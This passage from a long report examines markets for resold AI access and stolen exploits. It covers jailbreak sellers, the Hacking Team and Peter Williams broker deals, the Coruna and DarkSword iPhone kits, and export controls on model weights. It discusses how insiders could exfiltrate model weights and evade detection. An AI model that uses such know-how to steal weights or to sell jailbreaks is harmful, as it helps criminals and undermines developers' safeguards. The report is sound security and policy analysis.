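Many customers of transfer stations are developers looking for lower prices, according to Unit 42. The scientists in Zhang and colleagues' study mostly wanted models they couldn't easily buy where they lived. Sysdig's 2024 research found sellers catering to people whom a model developer had banned and to buyers in sanctioned countries. Kirk adds that some resellers' websites look so professional that customers may not realise they are breaking the model developer's rules.

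Criminals have another reason to avoid using their own accounts. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* notes that developers close accounts linked to attacks and that a payment method leaves a trail for investigators. When a criminal uses a stolen account, the developer sees the victim's name.

The reseller, however, can see every request, because each one passes through its computers. Unit 42 warns that resellers can search these requests for passwords and other secrets. Payment may also identify the buyer. The resellers Okta studied took cryptocurrency, but Sysdig found a marketplace that also accepted PayPal, and some of the services in Zhang and colleagues' study accepted Alipay or WeChat. PayPal, Alipay and WeChat accounts are usually tied to a real person. So a buyer may be hidden from the developer but exposed to anyone who obtains the reseller's records, through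 a leak or a lawsuit such as Microsoft's against a group of access resellers.

### Listings after a hosted model disappears

When a developer withdraws a hosted model, users might look for it on underground markets. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. ZeroFox, using sources dated up to 16 June, found no one on Telegram offering jailbreaks for either model, although sellers were advertising jailbreaks for older versions of Claude.

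This is only weak evidence that the suspension created no market. Four days is a short time, and a search for jailbreaks could miss people selling logins. A jailbreak is useless for a model that is switched off, but if some customers keep access while others lose it, the remaining logins become more valuable. A better test would track the price of such logins for a few months before and after a suspension.

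The US agencies' advisory suggests that restricted users got access to Fable 5 at some point. It accuses Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from the model to train Kimi K3, even though Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Moonshot could have collected the data before, during or after the suspension.

An earlier withdrawal had a clearer effect. On 4 January 2024 OpenAI retired two of its early models, and three of the paid chatbots that Lin, Liao and colleagues had obtained stopped working. The sellers had access to OpenAI's servers but no copy of the weights, so they could have stayed in business only by switching their customers to a different model.

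## What exploit brokers pay and on what terms

Most known prices for stolen accounts and hacking chatbots come from advertisements. Exploit prices also appear in signed contracts and in a criminal case that established roughly how much a thief received. These records give some idea of how far advertised prices can be from what sellers receive.

### How a brokered sale works

The contracts became public in July 2015, when someone leaked the emails of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) used the emails to reconstruct the company's dealings with about a dozen suppliers and would-be suppliers of exploits. Many suppliers sold only to governments, and the company couldn't get the best exploits, particularly for iPhones, so its prices are a guide to the lower end of the market.

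Brokers often began a sale by emailing clients a catalogue of short entries, each with a code name, the software the exploit worked on, any special conditions and sometimes a price. An entry had to interest buyers without telling them where the flaw was. Tsyrklevich thought some entries were specific enough for a skilled reader to look for the flaw.

The two sides then had to agree which versions of the software the exploit would work on. In 2014 Hacking Team bought an exploit for Adobe Reader, a PDF viewer, through the US broker Netragard. It paid $80,500, down from an asking price of $100,000. During testing it found that the exploit failed on Windows 8.1. Netragard pointed out that the specification didn't include it, and the developer offered to add it for another $30,000.

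Buyers usually tested an exploit before paying, so the seller had to hand it over first. A Russian freelancer gave Hacking Team three days to test an exploit for Flash, a program that played video and animation in web browsers. The company offered to fly him to Milan to watch, but he trusted it to test without him. Hacking Team also seems to have trusted a vendor with questionable credentials and bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit.

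Sellers charged more for exclusive rights to an exploit. The freelancer charged between $39,000 and $45,000 for a non-exclusive sale of a Flash exploit and about three times as much for an exclusive one. Another broker asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive use, only 20% less. The freelancer presumably expected to find about three buyers if he sold non-exclusively, while the Firefox prices suggest that the broker expected barely more than one. Buyers who paid for exclusivity had to trust the seller not to sell the exploit to anyone else.

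Paying in instalments protected the buyer if the software's maker fixed the flaw. For the first Flash exploit, Hacking Team agreed to pay $20,000 at once, then $15,000 and $10,000 in monthly payments that would stop if Adobe issued a patch. Netragard's contract split any price above $40,000 into instalments of 50%, 25% and 25%, and reduced the total if a patch came out before the last instalment.

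Some sellers also promised a replacement if the exploit was patched. In April 2015 the freelancer sold Hacking Team a third Flash exploit for $39,000. A patch came out within a month, and he supplied another exploit for free. In total, Hacking Team paid him at most $124,000 for four exploits, or $31,000 each.

Many of the asking prices in the emails never led to a sale. One broker cut the price of a Windows exploit from $150,000 to $95,000, but Hacking Team still doesn't seem to have bought it. A Singaporean firm asked for the equivalent of $360,000 for an exploit that only extended an attacker's control within Internet Explorer. Tsyrklevich suspected the firm was trying to offload old or overpriced exploits.

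### Published offers for phone exploits

Brokers publish much higher prices for phone exploits. The most valuable product is a zero-click chain, a series of exploits that together take over a phone without its owner doing anything. A one-click chain needs a small action from the owner, such as opening a link.

| Year | Broker | Product | Highest published offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone exploit | $500,000 |
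| 2019 | Zerodium | Zero-click iPhone chain | $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | Full chain for iPhone or Android | $3 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | Some phone exploits | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click chain sent by text message | $9 million |

SecurityWeek reported Zerodium's 2015 list, which the firm seems to have published partly to attract researchers who normally report flaws to software makers for a reward. SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks* gives the later Zerodium figure, and its *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* gives both Crowdfense figures.

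The $30 million in that headline was Crowdfense's budget for the whole programme. Three purchases at the top price of $9 million would have used $27 million of it, so most payments must have been planned at well below that price. According to SC Media's *Crowdfense Expands Exploit Acquisition Program*, the range started at $10,000, with up to $5 million for Android exploits and $3 million for Chrome.

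Operation Zero, a Russian broker, announced in September 2023 that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for some phone exploits. SecurityWeek reported that its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said rival brokers were probably offering more than their public lists suggested and hadn't updated them. A published maximum can therefore be too low. It can also be too high, because a broker can advertise a price for years without buying anything at that price.

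### What Peter Williams was promised and paid

The best evidence of what a broker pays comes from the case of Peter Williams. He worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the American government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight of Trenchant's tools and sold them to the broker Operation Zero. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and he received $1.3 million.

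That averages $162,500 received per tool, against about $500,000 promised. The promised amounts varied widely. In Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, the journalist Kim Zetter gives the amounts in three contracts: $240,000 for the first tool in 2022, $2 million for another in late 2023, and $500,000 for the last in June 2025. These total $2.74 million, which leaves about $250,000 of the promised money for each of the other five tools.

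Williams can't have collected the full $2 million. The $500,000 contract provided for an initial $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000 each, and he had received the first payment by August 2025. If his total was $1.3 million, the seven earlier tools together brought in only about $1 million. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* says he may have received more, because the court papers count only upfront payments. The Justice Department's announcement gives $1.3 million without that qualification.

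The contracts explain at least part of the gap. Operation Zero promised an upfront payment once it confirmed a tool worked, and further payments if the tool kept working. One contract also provided for at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. If a software maker's patch broke an exploit, Williams could earn more by supplying a version that got around the patch. The FBI caught him before the last two payments on the final contract arrived. It isn't clear how much of the rest of the gap came from exploits that stopped working and how much from the broker not paying.

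The support terms also show that an insider can sell continuing updates, which a one-time thief can't. Williams still worked at Trenchant, so he could offer updates and new tools. This gave the broker a reason to keep paying him and gave him a reason to deliver working code. An employee who stole a model from an AI developer could similarly offer newer versions, which would make the stolen copy much easier to sell than one taken by a hacker who broke in once.

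Both the advertised offer and the agreed price are known for one contract, Williams's $2 million deal with Operation Zero. Court papers describe the deal as consistent with the offer the firm advertised in September 2023. The price was within the advertised range but only a tenth of the maximum, and Williams received at most about half of the $2 million. Prosecutors said he chose the firm because it paid the highest rates on the open market, so its advertising seems to have attracted him.

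Accounts of the case often compare the $1.3 million with an estimated loss of $35 million, a figure that CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* attributes to the Justice Department. The two figures cover different things, because the $35 million is what Williams told the FBI that just two of the eight tools were worth, approximately. Prosecutors later based their restitution request on his estimate. It averages $17.5 million per tool for those two, but gives little indication of what the other six were worth.

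The $35 million was also an estimate of the revenue Trenchant might lose from all its customers, while Operation Zero was paying for copies. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, explains why one exploit can have many lawful customers. An intelligence agency that wants to stay hidden for years won't share its best exploits with a police force that may have to explain its methods in court, so each needs its own supplier. A theft that exposes a tool could cost the company all those sales, even if the thief sold it only once.

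Zero Day reported that in May 2026 the court ordered Williams to pay his former employers $10 million in restitution, on top of the $1.3 million already agreed. The total is less than a third of what prosecutors had asked for but almost nine times what he is known to have received. The companies' evidence about their losses is sealed, so outsiders can't tell which estimate is more accurate.

### What sellers and brokers know of each other

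Williams used the name "John Taylor" with Operation Zero, both for an encrypted email account and on every contract he signed. He took payment in cryptocurrency and passed the money through several accounts before it reached banks in the US and Australia. He also removed details in the stolen code that pointed to himself or Trenchant.

The broker may never have learned who he was. It probably guessed that he wasn't a hobbyist, since one person was supplying professional tools over three years. It could protect itself without knowing his name by testing the code and holding back part of the price.

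Williams knew more about the buyer. Operation Zero advertised publicly and said in a September 2023 announcement, quoted in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), that the exploits were for a "non-NATO country". The Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2025) charged that he knew and intended that the secrets would go to a buyer in Russia. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that Operation Zero would resell them to the Russian government, since the broker also had commercial customers.

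Prosecutors did not name the broker in the case, calling it "Company 3". Reporters identified it as Operation Zero from details that prosecutors read aloud in court, and the US Treasury confirmed this when it sanctioned the firm in February 2026.

In the Hacking Team deals, intermediary companies gave both sides some cover. Netragard claimed to sell only to buyers in the US, so Hacking Team bought through an American representative, with Netragard's knowledge and agreement. The contract allowed Netragard to keep its developers' identities secret and barred Hacking Team from recruiting them for a year.

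These precautions worked only if everyone was careful. Another broker encrypted its catalogues, but Hacking Team's staff forwarded them unencrypted, so many were readable when the emails leaked. Tsyrklevich also noticed that one of Netragard's anonymous entries matched the Russian freelancer's description of a Flash exploit. The freelancer had dealt with Hacking Team under his real name, so the leak probably revealed who had supplied Netragard.

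### How Williams was caught

The first warning of the theft came in October 2024, when the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. The company confirmed that an unauthorised seller outside the US was offering a component of one of its products. Trenchant chose Williams, who had just become general manager, to oversee the internal investigation.

The investigation found no break-in to the secure network, which had no connection to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer whom the company suspected of taking Chrome exploits, and the company later fired him. The developer said he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome ones. Williams kept selling, and in June he sent Operation Zero the last tool, a few days before he was due to talk to the FBI.

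At that meeting, on 2 July, Williams told the agents that the most likely method was for someone with access to copy the code onto a phone or portable drive. He later admitted doing this himself, in Washington and Sydney. The agents interviewed him again on 6 August, and he confessed after about an hour, when they showed him receipts for his cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison.

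Zetter doesn't report how the FBI obtained the receipts and contracts. It had them before it searched the seller's house, so they may have come from a company that handled his email or payments, or from the broker's records. The false name didn't protect him once investigators could trace the money to a bank account he controlled. His written contracts had been of little use against a buyer he couldn't take to court, and they helped prove the case against him.

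### How long a zero-day lasts

A buyer deciding between one payment and several needs to know how soon an exploit is likely to stop working. The most widely cited estimates come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute. It examines more than 200 zero-day flaws and their exploits, which a private group collected between 2002 and 2016.

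RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* estimates that a flaw stayed publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after it was first discovered. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. For a typical stockpile, the report estimates that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. These figures come from separate calculations and don't fit a single constant rate. They also leave out anyone who found the same flaw and kept it secret, which would worry an intelligence agency most.

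If a quarter of flaws become public within 18 months and the risk is spread evenly, a seller has about a 3% chance of losing an exploit in any two-month period. Being paid over two months, as the freelancer was, would then cost a seller very little on average. But he lost one of his first three sales within a month. Three sales are far too few to estimate a rate, though the risk may have been higher for Flash, because many researchers were looking for flaws in it at the time, while RAND's average covers much more obscure software.

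Even a flaw in popular software could go unfixed for more than a year. Adobe took about 18 months after the first sale to fix the flaw in the first Flash exploit. It still didn't know about the second flaw when the emails leaked, 18 months after Hacking Team bought that exploit. The two flaws were so similar that Hacking Team had worried one patch would fix both. The freelancer replied that Adobe was bad at finding related flaws, and Adobe did fix the first without finding the second.

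### Whether AI has changed prices

RAND collected its data when people still found nearly all the flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit them and which types they find. If more people and machines are searching the same code, two of them should be more likely to find the same flaw than in 2017.

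Observed prices are much harder to find. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* collected the public price lists available in early 2026, and Crowdfense's was still the one from 2024. Williams signed his last contract in June 2025. The list and the contract both predate Claude Mythos Preview, which arrived in April 2026. Even an unchanged list wouldn't prove that prices had held, since brokers can change what they pay without updating their lists.

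In October 2025, Apple doubled its top reward for reporting a zero-click chain from $1 million to $2 million and raised its reward for a one-click chain from $250,000 to $1 million. These are published offers from Apple, which wants to fix the flaws, and they too came before Mythos Preview. The increases may show that Apple wanted more reports, but they don't show what brokers were paying.

In September 2019 Zerodium cut its offer for a one-click iPhone chain from $1.5 million to $1 million, and its founder said that the market was "flooded" with iPhone exploits, according to 9to5Mac (2019). Buyers have an obvious interest in telling sellers that their goods are common, but Crowdfense's director agreed that more iPhone chains were on the market, while adding that not all of them were good enough for intelligence work, according to Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There Are More iPhone Hacks on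 the Market*. Zerodium left its $2 million offer for a zero-click iPhone chain unchanged. AI that finds flaws cheaply could have a similarly uneven effect on prices, since turning a list of flaws into a reliable chain that takes over a phone unnoticed still takes more work.

The predictions for 2026 go beyond what the prices show. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026) argues that finding flaws no longer commands a premium and that the bottleneck is moving to fixing them. If so, ordinary flaws should get cheaper, but an exploit could keep its value while the software's maker works through a backlog of repairs.

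In *Introducing the Half-Day* (August 2026), d'Antoine coined the term "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models are searching intensively. The buyer has to assume that someone else will soon find the flaw, or already has. Exclusivity also means much less, because even an honest seller can't stop a model from giving a rival the same exploit. D'Antoine offers no prices and works for a security firm in this business, so this is an informed forecast by someone with a stake in the market.

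Even if the forecast is right, government buyers may not save money. Suppose a $2 million exploit chain used to work for 20 months, so a month of access to a target's phone cost $100,000. If AI cut the price by 75%, to $500,000, and the working life to two and a half months, a month of access would cost $200,000, twice as much as before.

Buyers would also be less willing to pay up front if exploits stopped working sooner. Williams is known to have collected about a third of what his contracts promised, and a seller whose exploit might last only weeks would have to accept even more of the price in later payments that may never come.

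## How exploit tools pass from one buyer to the next

Customers who buy exploits from brokers can resell them. Contracts and court papers record some first sales, but later sales rarely leave paperwork. Most of what researchers know about later owners comes from catching exploits in use.

### Coruna

The best documented case is Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that form five chains. The chains cover every version of iOS from 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes three very different users of the kit during 2025.

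In February, Google captured part of an exploit chain that a surveillance company's customer was using against carefully chosen targets. Google names neither the company nor the customer. That summer, the same exploit kit appeared on many hacked Ukrainian websites, which delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. Google suspects a Russian espionage group was responsible. By the end of the year, the kit was on a very large number of fake Chinese finance websites, which attacked vulnerable iPhones anywhere in the world. The criminals behind these sites operated from China and wanted cryptocurrency, so their version searched phones for wallets and the phrases that unlock them.

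Google linked the three through their code. The exploits came inside a JavaScript program that Google first saw in February and that disguised its text in a simple but unusual way. The Ukrainian websites and the fake finance sites served an identical program with the same exploits. The criminals also once put up the debug version, which programmers use for testing, and by mistake left all the exploits' code names readable, which revealed the name Coruna.

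The notes inside the exploits were in native English, but the wallet-stealing program's logs were in Chinese, so the criminals had probably added their own program to someone else's exploits.

Google says it is unclear how the kit spread, but that its path "suggests an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". The inference is reasonable, because groups with such different aims are unlikely to have each built the same expensive tool or shared it for free. But a single supplier could have sold it to all three, or someone could have stolen it. The criminals could also have copied it from an infected website, although a website would normally serve the finished version, and they had the debug version. Google reports no seller, price or payment, so this is weaker evidence of a trade than a reported sale would be.

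In January 2024, 13 months before Google first saw the kit, Apple fixed the browser flaw that the kit's newest exploit chain depended on. All three users were therefore attacking phones whose owners had not updated them.

After a patch, an exploit kit that is nearly useless to a spy agency may still be worth a good deal to a thief. Suppose that 5% of iPhone owners never update (an invented figure). An agency interested in 100 particular iPhone owners can still reach about five of them, who may not be the ones it most wants. A thief who can bring ten million iPhone owners to a website can still reach 500,000 of them.

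iVerify, a phone security company that studied the kit independently, estimated that the criminal campaign had affected at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026).

### Where Coruna came from

Two former employees of L3Harris, Trenchant's parent company, told TechCrunch in March 2026 that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. One said Coruna was the internal name of a component. Both spoke anonymously, but they knew the company's iPhone tools, so their account is fairly good evidence of the kit's origin.

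Other accounts state the kit's origin with more certainty than the evidence supports. Rocky Cole, iVerify's co-founder, told TechCrunch that Trenchant and the US government were the best explanation so far, but that he wasn't saying so definitively. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) states without qualification that the United States built the kit and that someone later leaked or stole it and resold it. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, writes that TechCrunch reported a definite US origin, but the former employee had used the word "definitely" only about the component's name.

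Coruna exploits two of the flaws behind Operation Triangulation, a hacking campaign that the Russian security firm Kaspersky exposed in 2023 and that the Russian government blamed on the United States. Boris Larin of Kaspersky argued that anyone could have used the two flaws, because their details had long been public. But Kaspersky's own analysis also found that one of Coruna's exploits is a direct update of Triangulation's code, according to daily.dev's summary, *Coruna framework*. Public descriptions of a flaw can't easily explain that, so the finding points to a common author, though it doesn't identify who that was.

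Peter Williams may have sold Coruna to Operation Zero, but this is only an inference. He sold the broker eight Trenchant tools, some of the dates fit, and the US Treasury says the broker resold stolen tools "to at least one unauthorized user", according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. The court papers don't identify the tools, and the Treasury didn't name the user.

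The theory is right only if Trenchant built the kit, Williams sold it, and Operation Zero passed it, directly or indirectly, to the suspected Russian group. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Even if the theory is right, it doesn't explain how the criminals in China got the kit.

Williams supplied better evidence that exploits move between brokers. Zero Day reported that he told the FBI he had recognised code used by a South Korean broker as code he "wrote and sold" to Operation Zero. He later sold Operation Zero at least one more tool. It is unclear from his account whether the South Korean broker bought the code from Operation Zero or from an intermediary, or how much it paid.

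The discovery should have worried him, because wider use makes a software maker more likely to notice an exploit and fix the flaw, and he would then have lost his later payments.

### DarkSword

DarkSword, a newer exploit chain for iOS 18.4 to 18.7, seems to have reached several customers at about the same time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes its use in four countries within about three months. In November 2025 an unidentified group used it against people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat page. Google linked attacks in Turkey that month and in Malaysia in January to customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company. By December the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was using DarkSword in Ukraine.

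All of them used nearly the same loader, the program that chooses an exploit to suit the phone. The copy used in Saudi Arabia had a bug, absent from the others, that made it choose the wrong exploit on some phones. PARS Defense had added encryption to its copy. On the Ukrainian websites, a comment in Russian suggested that its writer didn't know whether the exploits still needed one of the settings. Such a comment is more likely to come from a customer than from the product's developer.

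Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes that each group adapted a common base from DarkSword's developers. This looks more like a supplier making several non-exclusive sales than one owner passing on an old tool, although Google didn't see any payments here either.

DarkSword then became free when its code ended up on GitHub by accident. By August 2026, at least seven or eight groups were using it, according to *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub* (Antipov, 2026), which reports research by the security firm Censys. Censys also examined files from 100 websites. The password-stealing code was identical on all of them, and almost half had no working exploit chain, so counting websites would greatly exaggerate the number of separate attackers.

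Criminals with the exploits still needed iPhone owners to visit their pages, and there was already a market where they could buy visitors. *DeadTag* (Helme, 2026) describes an operator who bought more than 660 expired web addresses once owned by advertising and analytics companies. Thousands of websites, with an estimated 135 million visits a month, were still loading code from those addresses. The operator redirected selected visitors, presumably to the highest bidder. Most went to ordinary scams, but one buyer sent iPhone owners to a page that carried both Coruna and DarkSword.

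Another operation bought its own advertisements. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) connected it to more than 480 web addresses and to targets in over 47 countries. The operation's software recorded which advertising campaign had brought in the victim of each stolen wallet.

*Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that by November 2026, criminal campaigns using these two kits accounted for about 75% of the iPhone infections that iVerify detected. Among users of its consumer product, iVerify found about one infection for every 935 checks. People who install such a product may be more worried about infection than most, or at greater risk of it, so the rate doesn't apply to iPhone owners in general.

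The leaked MoldyRoost code had places for two newer kits. A comment on one described it as filling the gap after Coruna, and the other was for phones patched against DarkSword. Some necessary files were missing, so it isn't clear how well either kit worked. But a seller could still charge for kits like these, because the older ones don't work on those phones. On 3,821 Philippine casino sites that sent iPhones to Coruna or DarkSword, visitors with iOS 26 received no exploit, according to ThreatRoundup's *3,821 Philippine Casino Sites Hide an iPhone Exploit Frame* (2026).

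### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) as proof and invited bids in bitcoin for the password to a second, encrypted batch. After failing to sell the tools, the group gave them away.

The free tools were excellent proof, because Cisco, which makes network equipment, confirmed that they exploited real flaws in its products. But the auction's terms were very poor for bidders. Losing bidders wouldn't get their money back, and the group would decide when the auction ended. It also promised to publish more files if the bids reached a million bitcoins, then worth over $500 million. By October the auction had taken in about two bitcoins, or a little over $1,000.

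The group then tried crowdfunding and fixed prices, including 750 bitcoins for a set of Windows tools in January 2017, but no buyer is known. In April it published the password to the auctioned files. Days later it released a batch of Windows tools for free, including an exploit called EternalBlue.

Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed the patch. In May, WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. NotPetya followed in June. It spread through EternalBlue and other methods, and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. When Coruna became public, Cole called it a potential "EternalBlue moment", CyberScoop reported.

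In the formula for a buyer's ceiling, the chance that the files were genuine was close to one, yet they didn't sell. Buyers also need some assurance that the seller will deliver and won't give the goods to everyone else. A serious buyer would have had to send money publicly to people the NSA was certainly looking for. Some researchers suspected that Russian intelligence was behind the group and that the auction was for show, in which case the low bids are weak evidence of what the tools could have fetched in private.

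The people who tried to sell Mistral's code in 2026 made a similar threat to give it away if nobody paid. A seller loses nothing by publishing goods that nobody will buy, and doing so makes the next threat more believable. EternalBlue showed that unsold goods can still do enormous harm.

### Exploits and models compared

Exploits and copied model weights differ in ways that affect who would want them second-hand.

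| Property | Exploit | Copied model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | Stops working on each device that installs a fix | Keeps working, but loses value as better models appear |
| File size | Often under a few megabytes | From half a gigabyte to thousands of gigabytes |
| Cost of use | Very little per device, once the attacker can reach victims | From an ordinary phone to a server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars |
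| Proof that it works | Run it on a device with the right software | Ask new, hard questions, then check that the delivered file gives the same answers |
| Free substitutes | Common for old software, rare for current phones | Open-weight models a few months behind |
| Value of secrecy | Keeps the software's maker from fixing the flaw | Preserves a lead over rivals and hides the thief |
| Repair by the maker | Possible on any device that installs the fix | Not possible on someone else's copy |

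The biggest difference is that Apple could weaken every copy of Coruna without knowing who had one, because the fix goes to the phones under attack. Other companies can help get the fix installed. On 30 November 2026, WhatsApp announced that it would require people with vulnerable versions of iOS to update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026). WhatsApp didn't name the exploits it was worried about, but the article describes Coruna and DarkSword as likely.

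No software patch can disable a copied model the way it can disable an exploit. Software makers could fix the flaws the model is good at finding, which would make it less useful for hacking for a while. But the model could look for flaws in other programs, and it would be just as good at writing fraudulent emails.

A model is harder to steal than an exploit tool because it is much larger. One module in the criminals' version of Coruna took up about 257 kilobytes. A compressed trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes, about two million times as much, and would take around 11 hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. This gives a developer time to notice a theft over the network. Size is less of an obstacle to an insider like Williams, who carried files out on a portable drive, since a pocket-sized drive can hold 500 gigabytes.

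Large models are also expensive to run, which should prevent many people who would use a free exploit from using one. The groups that picked up DarkSword needed only a web server and some visitors.

Neither the exploit trade nor the model trade has solved the problem of proving quality to buyers. An exploit is easier to test than a model because it either takes over the test phone or doesn't, while a model's answers have to be judged. But testing an exploit gives the buyer a chance to copy it, and a model's seller can demonstrate the model without handing over the file.

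Exploits depend on secrecy more than models do. Each attack with an exploit risks exposing it to defenders such as Google, which obtained all of Coruna through the criminals' mass campaign. A spy agency therefore has a strong reason to keep criminals away from an exploit it still uses. But a second copy of a model doesn't stop the first from working, so an owner who no longer needs a lead over rivals loses much less by passing the model on.

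Stolen models would also be harder to trace. Google could follow Coruna because each attack delivered part of the kit to the victim's phone. Someone who receives a fraudulent email written by a model gets only the text, while the weights stay on the sender's computer. A model could pass through three owners, as Coruna may have done, without any of them exposing the weights. The lack of a known resale is therefore weaker evidence that none has happened for models than it would be for exploits.

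Yet resale should be less profitable for models than for exploit tools. Coruna was still in demand almost two years after the patch because a thief couldn't easily get another tool that did the same job on those phones. By the time a government was ready to part with a stolen model, most criminals could probably download a better one for free.

That argument depends on developers continuing to publish strong open-weight models. If they stopped, or kept one especially useful skill out of those models, an old stolen model would hold its value longer, and a resale market like the one for used exploits would become more plausible.

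## Export controls, sanctions and other legal powers

Governments can make it an offence to export, buy or even keep a copied model, although they can't patch the copy itself. In the most drastic use of such a power so far, a US export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models worldwide for almost three weeks. Anthropic could do this because it still controlled every known copy.

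### How US export control works

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover products with both civilian and military uses.

An exporter usually starts with the control list, which numbers each kind of controlled item and sets out exports to which destinations need a licence. An unlisted item can still need one if the exporter knows it is going to a forbidden user or for a forbidden purpose, such as the work of Russian military intelligence.

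BIS can also tell a single company by private letter that a particular export now needs a licence. This "is-informed" letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

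An export can happen without anything leaving the country. If a US company gives controlled source code to an engineer in California who is a French citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, and doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents. A developer whose foreign staff work directly with the weights of a controlled model would probably be making deemed exports every day.

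The regulations exclude published software and technology, meaning anything the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. This leaves open-weight models largely outside export control. A developer may need a licence to send weights privately to a firm in Shanghai, but it doesn't need one to post the same weights publicly for anyone in the world to download. Someone who shares an old copy of a deleted open-weight model wouldn't normally need one either. A stolen file that a thief posts for free is harder to classify, because the developer never lifted its restrictions and the thief had no right to lift them.

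### The 2013 controls on hacking software

This argument about publication and sharing arose over exploit tools a decade earlier. In December 2013 the 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which agree on common control lists and then write them into their own laws, added software and equipment for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software". The term roughly meant code that gets around a device's defences to take data or change how a program runs. The list covered the console a spy would use to control an infected phone, but not the intrusion software itself, so that a person who carried the phone across a border wouldn't become an exporter.

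The list also covered technology for developing intrusion software, and security researchers objected that this could include an ordinary description of a flaw. When BIS proposed a US version in May 2015, Google said it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences, because discussing a flaw with a foreign colleague could count as an export. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year over the same concern. Most of the paperwork would have fallen on people who found flaws in order to fix them, while a secretive broker could have avoided it by not applying for a licence.

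BIS dropped the draft. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted information shared to report flaws or respond to attacks, and a narrower US rule took effect in March 2022.

The controls did affect a company that operated openly. In 2016, the year after Hacking Team's emails leaked, Italy withdrew the company's general export permission, so it had to apply for individual licences to sell outside the European Union. Russia also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but export controls don't cover a Russian broker's sales to Russian customers.

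### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security put model weights on the control list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which was mostly about chips, created entry 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to JD Supra, exporting the weights to any country would have required a licence if training the model had taken 10²⁶ or more operations (additions and multiplications).

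A common estimate of training operations is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or piece of a word. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out in 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. If one H100 chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 25,000 of them would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶. Only a handful of companies could train such a model in early 2025.

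The rule had large exemptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* lists open-weight models of any size, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they were above the threshold. Companies based in the US and certain allied countries could also export their own closed weights without a licence to most places, but not to countries under a US arms embargo. They would have had to meet strict security conditions to store the most advanced weights abroad.

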